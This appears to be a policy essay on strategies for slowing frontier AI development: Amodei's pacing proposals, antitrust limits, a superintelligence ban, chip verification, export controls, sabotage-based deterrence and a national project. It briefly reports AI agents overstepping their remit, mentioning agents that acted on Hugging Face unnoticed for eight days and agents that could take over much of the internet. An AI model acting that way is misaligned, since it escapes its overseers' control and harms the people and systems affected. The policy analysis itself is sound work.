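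The most detailed plan is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. Current models show many of these failures, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. The plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

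*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed turning much of this into law. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their training as well as their release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve their successors. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

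Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the postponement gains only two to three days, mainly because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this median is slightly too low.

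Waiting periods slow AI progress more in Lifland's model. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of three and a half to five months would therefore use up about 30 to 80 percent of that lead, unless China slowed down too.

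Outsiders also cannot check a delay that a company imposes on itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay is probably real, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates. But the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

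On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

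A common measure would help rivals check whether they were all following the same rule. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check it or say what happens to a company that breaks it. OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested the measure, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The measure also leaves out how many copies of a model run together, as does the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

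President Trump has refused to organise a slowdown. He told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins." Companies would therefore have to coordinate a slowdown among themselves, which may be illegal.

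### Is an agreement among companies legal?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, for example by cutting their combined output. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs cite the supportive public replies that the other companies' leaders gave on the day of the essay. They object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

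Antitrust specialists disagree about how strong such a case would be. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies hurt themselves by talking about speed. In his view, if they had agreed on safety procedures instead, slower releases would have been a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition and are lawful.

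An older case suggests that companies should not rely on good motives as a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement to run a particular safety test would be easier to defend than an agreement to release models less often.

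According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". The administration and David Sacks suspect that the companies want to keep out newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same complaint and questions whether evaluators are independent, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

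A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies may obey a government rule and may lobby for one together. Congress could also let companies make agreements under official supervision. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment with some protection from antitrust claims. Officials supervised those agreements, which guards against a cartel better than trusting the companies does.

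### A ban and how to check it

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human ability in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve an offending company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time, and Trump could veto it if the next Congress passed it.

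A ban is the most direct answer to structural risk, because no American company would gain by going first. But the legal definition may be hard to apply. According to a summary reported by MeriTalk, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models already match experts in many fields, so a company and the new department could disagree about whether a model met the definition. Such vagueness is a serious legal weakness in a bill that carries a criminal penalty.

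The ban would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. The sponsors therefore want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence development elsewhere, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* finds the plan careful but likens its politics to a fairy tale.

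Each government would need to know that the other had no secret data centre, that known data centres were not training forbidden models, and that researchers were not finding ways to do the same work with less computing power. Each condition is harder to check than the one before.

Governments could begin by registering chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to trace, but a large number running in one place use enough electricity to be noticed. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A thousand need only 1.4 megawatts and could be hidden in an ordinary office building.

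Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, rerun short stretches of the recorded training and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If a country secretly used 5 percent of its chips for forbidden work, a random check of 59 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those. The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the recording.

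States would need other methods in case the chips' own records failed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and information from people, such as whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think verification could work if several methods back one another up, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

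Research is the hardest part to monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for about five years to reach the limit. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a run at the limit would achieve what had originally taken 64 times as much computing power. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which inspectors cannot count or see from a satellite.

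A state can secretly break a ban that has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had none, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The ban had not removed the danger of an accident, and secrecy made an honest investigation impossible. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles worked much better. It gave American and Soviet inspectors access to each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. However, AI training runs are much harder to count than missiles.

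Those missile negotiations took six years, far longer than any likely American lead in AI. Lifland would therefore pause American research before trying to negotiate, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States could not do it alone. The plan's weak point is the initial pause, since China could use the talks to catch up. A fixed end date for the pause would limit that danger.

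### Holding rivals back

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead by making it harder for China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the methods: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. If these kept China a year behind instead of six months, American developers could spend an extra six months on safety and still finish first.

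The United States imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to thezvi, Amodei supports three bills to strengthen them. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to report their approximate location, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some sales, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Location checks would help counter smuggling. In a 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024.

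The controls have limited how much computing power China has, but have not stopped its companies from building good models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. Shortages gave the company a strong reason to use its chips efficiently. Distillation is also hard to prevent, because the copier needs only a model's answers. A developer can close accounts that ask enormous numbers of systematic questions, but the copier can spread the questions over more accounts.

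A more basic problem is that the strategy improves safety only if the leader spends the extra time on safety work, and chip rules don't require that. An American company with a longer lead over China still competes with other American companies a few months behind it. Export controls would therefore need an accompanying domestic rule, such as Amodei's waiting period.

Controls might also make the follower less careful. In some race models, a hostile state that is fairly close behind cuts corners to overtake. A shortage of chips could also lead a developer to cut corners, since testing large groups of agents takes a lot of computing power and the developer may prefer to use its chips for training. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and Moonshot made its model less capable at hacking, for safety reasons, while the controls were in force.

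The controls have increased mistrust. Chinese state media treated the September essay as an attempt to contain China, partly because Amodei openly wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China Daily described the proposed arrangement as a club that had drafted its rules before deciding whom to invite. Alberto quotes Global Times accusing the United States of using technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" to protect its dominance.

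These are official newspapers with an interest in ending the controls, but the suspicion has a reasonable basis. A Chinese official cannot easily tell whether an American who proposes a slowdown wants safety or a bigger lead, and Amodei wants both. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that the export controls may be justified but thinks emphasising them makes an agreement harder. He would emphasise dangers that both countries face, as Cold War arms control talks did.

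The United States could offer to relax the controls and sell China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn how China used it. Amodei would keep the controls in place while negotiating, which would preserve the American lead but give China less to gain from an agreement.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China might not simply accept defeat.

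### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the premise that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let itself be dominated by that rival. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

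Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe several levels of action. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly interfere with the training, for example through an insider or a cyberattack. It could then attack power supplies or cooling systems more openly, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each side would know this, neither would try to gain dominance. They want states to make this arrangement more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of their AI projects to avoid needless attacks. They also recommend keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

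The main attraction of this strategy is that it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It might even encourage a treaty, since both sides would be safer with inspections than with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, so the choice is between orderly and chaotic deterrence.

Critics doubt that states could detect the AI advances they are supposed to deter. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) makes this its main objection. A missile launch is obvious, whereas an important advance in AI may leave no visible sign. The strategy's most important threshold is AI improving itself with little human help, but Amodei describes this as a broad spectrum along which companies have been moving for years. OpenAI took eight days to notice what its own agents were doing to Hugging Face, and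 a foreign spy service might do no better.

As a partial remedy, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states set the limit much earlier, at something easier to observe, so that they have time to respond before the danger becomes extreme. An early limit would also restrict far more ordinary research, and the leading countries may already have passed any limit early enough to give them that time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or perfectly clear limits. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but its ambiguities nearly led to disaster more than once.

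Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. An AI project that expected attacks would probably move to hidden or underground sites, beyond the reach of outside evaluators and incident reporting.

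Some kinds of sabotage could cause the accidents that this strategy is supposed to prevent. If a saboteur secretly corrupts a model's training, the model might still work well enough for its developer to use it, and then behave dangerously. An ordinary accident could also look like sabotage. If a data centre's cooling failed at a tense moment, its owner might suspect the rival and retaliate. The two countries' new incident channel would help only if the owner believed the rival's denial.

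The strategy would do nothing to prevent most accidents. It deters a sudden bid for dominance, but the July attack was part of a routine test that no rival would have gone to war over.

### One national project

Some writers would end the race between American companies by combining their work in one state-run project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people at all mental tasks. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project that June in *Situational Awareness*, and argued that the United States would need it to protect the technology from Chinese spies and to have enough of a lead to make it safe.

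A single project could include safeguards that competing companies find hard to adopt. One director could stop all frontier training without losing customers. The project could keep its models on isolated computers, reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety research and give every team the same incident reports. Congress could require an independent inspector to approve each larger training run. State control guarantees none of these safeguards, so lawmakers would have to write them into the project's founding statute.

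The Los Alamos laboratory, which developed the first nuclear weapons, had excellent scientists and no commercial competitors, but it still repeated a fatal accident within a year. In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation there while experimenting by hand with a plutonium core. Nine months later another physicist, Louis Slotin, died after a similar experiment with the same core. The laboratory banned such experiments by hand only after the second accident.

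The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, and Congress split it up in 1974. A national AI project would need an outside regulator from the start, with staff cleared to see secret work.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought compared a single Western project with several and tentatively opposed the single project, mainly because it would give a few people enormous power. Forethought was unsure whether centralisation would slow the race with China, since a government project might alarm Chinese leaders into starting their own. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that such a race defeats its own purpose, because if superintelligence would give one state decisive power, its rivals would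 have good reason to attack before that state got it. A large, publicly announced project would also be an obvious target for sabotage.

### Lowering the risk or moving it

| Strategy | How it could prevent accidents | Where the risk may move |
|---|---|---|
| One country's companies slow down | More time to test and repair each model | To a rival that catches up |
| Ban or treaty with inspections | More time for every country that takes part | To secret projects and countries outside the treaty |
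| Holding rivals back | More time for the leader, if the leader uses it for safety | To a rival that cuts corners or hides its work |
| Threat of sabotage | Fewer sudden bids for dominance | From AI accidents to military crises |
| Single national project | No race between domestic companies | To one secretive organisation, and to rivals that speed up |

Whether slowing down lowers the total risk depends on how much more careless the rival is and how likely it is to build advanced AI first. Suppose the leading country has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and a 5 percent chance if it takes an extra year, while a less careful rival would have a 20 percent chance. If the extra year gives the rival a one in four chance of finishing first, the total risk is 8.75 percent, slightly lower than if the leading country hurries. At one in three, slowing down makes no difference,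 and above that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

If the rival is only as careless as the leader would be when rushing, slowing down always reduces the risk, even if the rival is likely to win. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown often argue about how far behind China is, but how careless its developers are compared with a rushing leader matters just as much. China's rules on releasing chatbots and Moonshot's changes to its model suggest that Chinese developers are not indifferent to safety, though foreigners know very little about how they test agents internally.

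The leader can also make slowing down safer by helping its rival become more careful. If shared testing methods cut the rival's accident risk from 20 to 12 percent, slowing down would lower the total risk as long as the leader's chance of losing its lead stayed below 71 percent. A government that also fears what the rival would do with a working system would not accept such odds.
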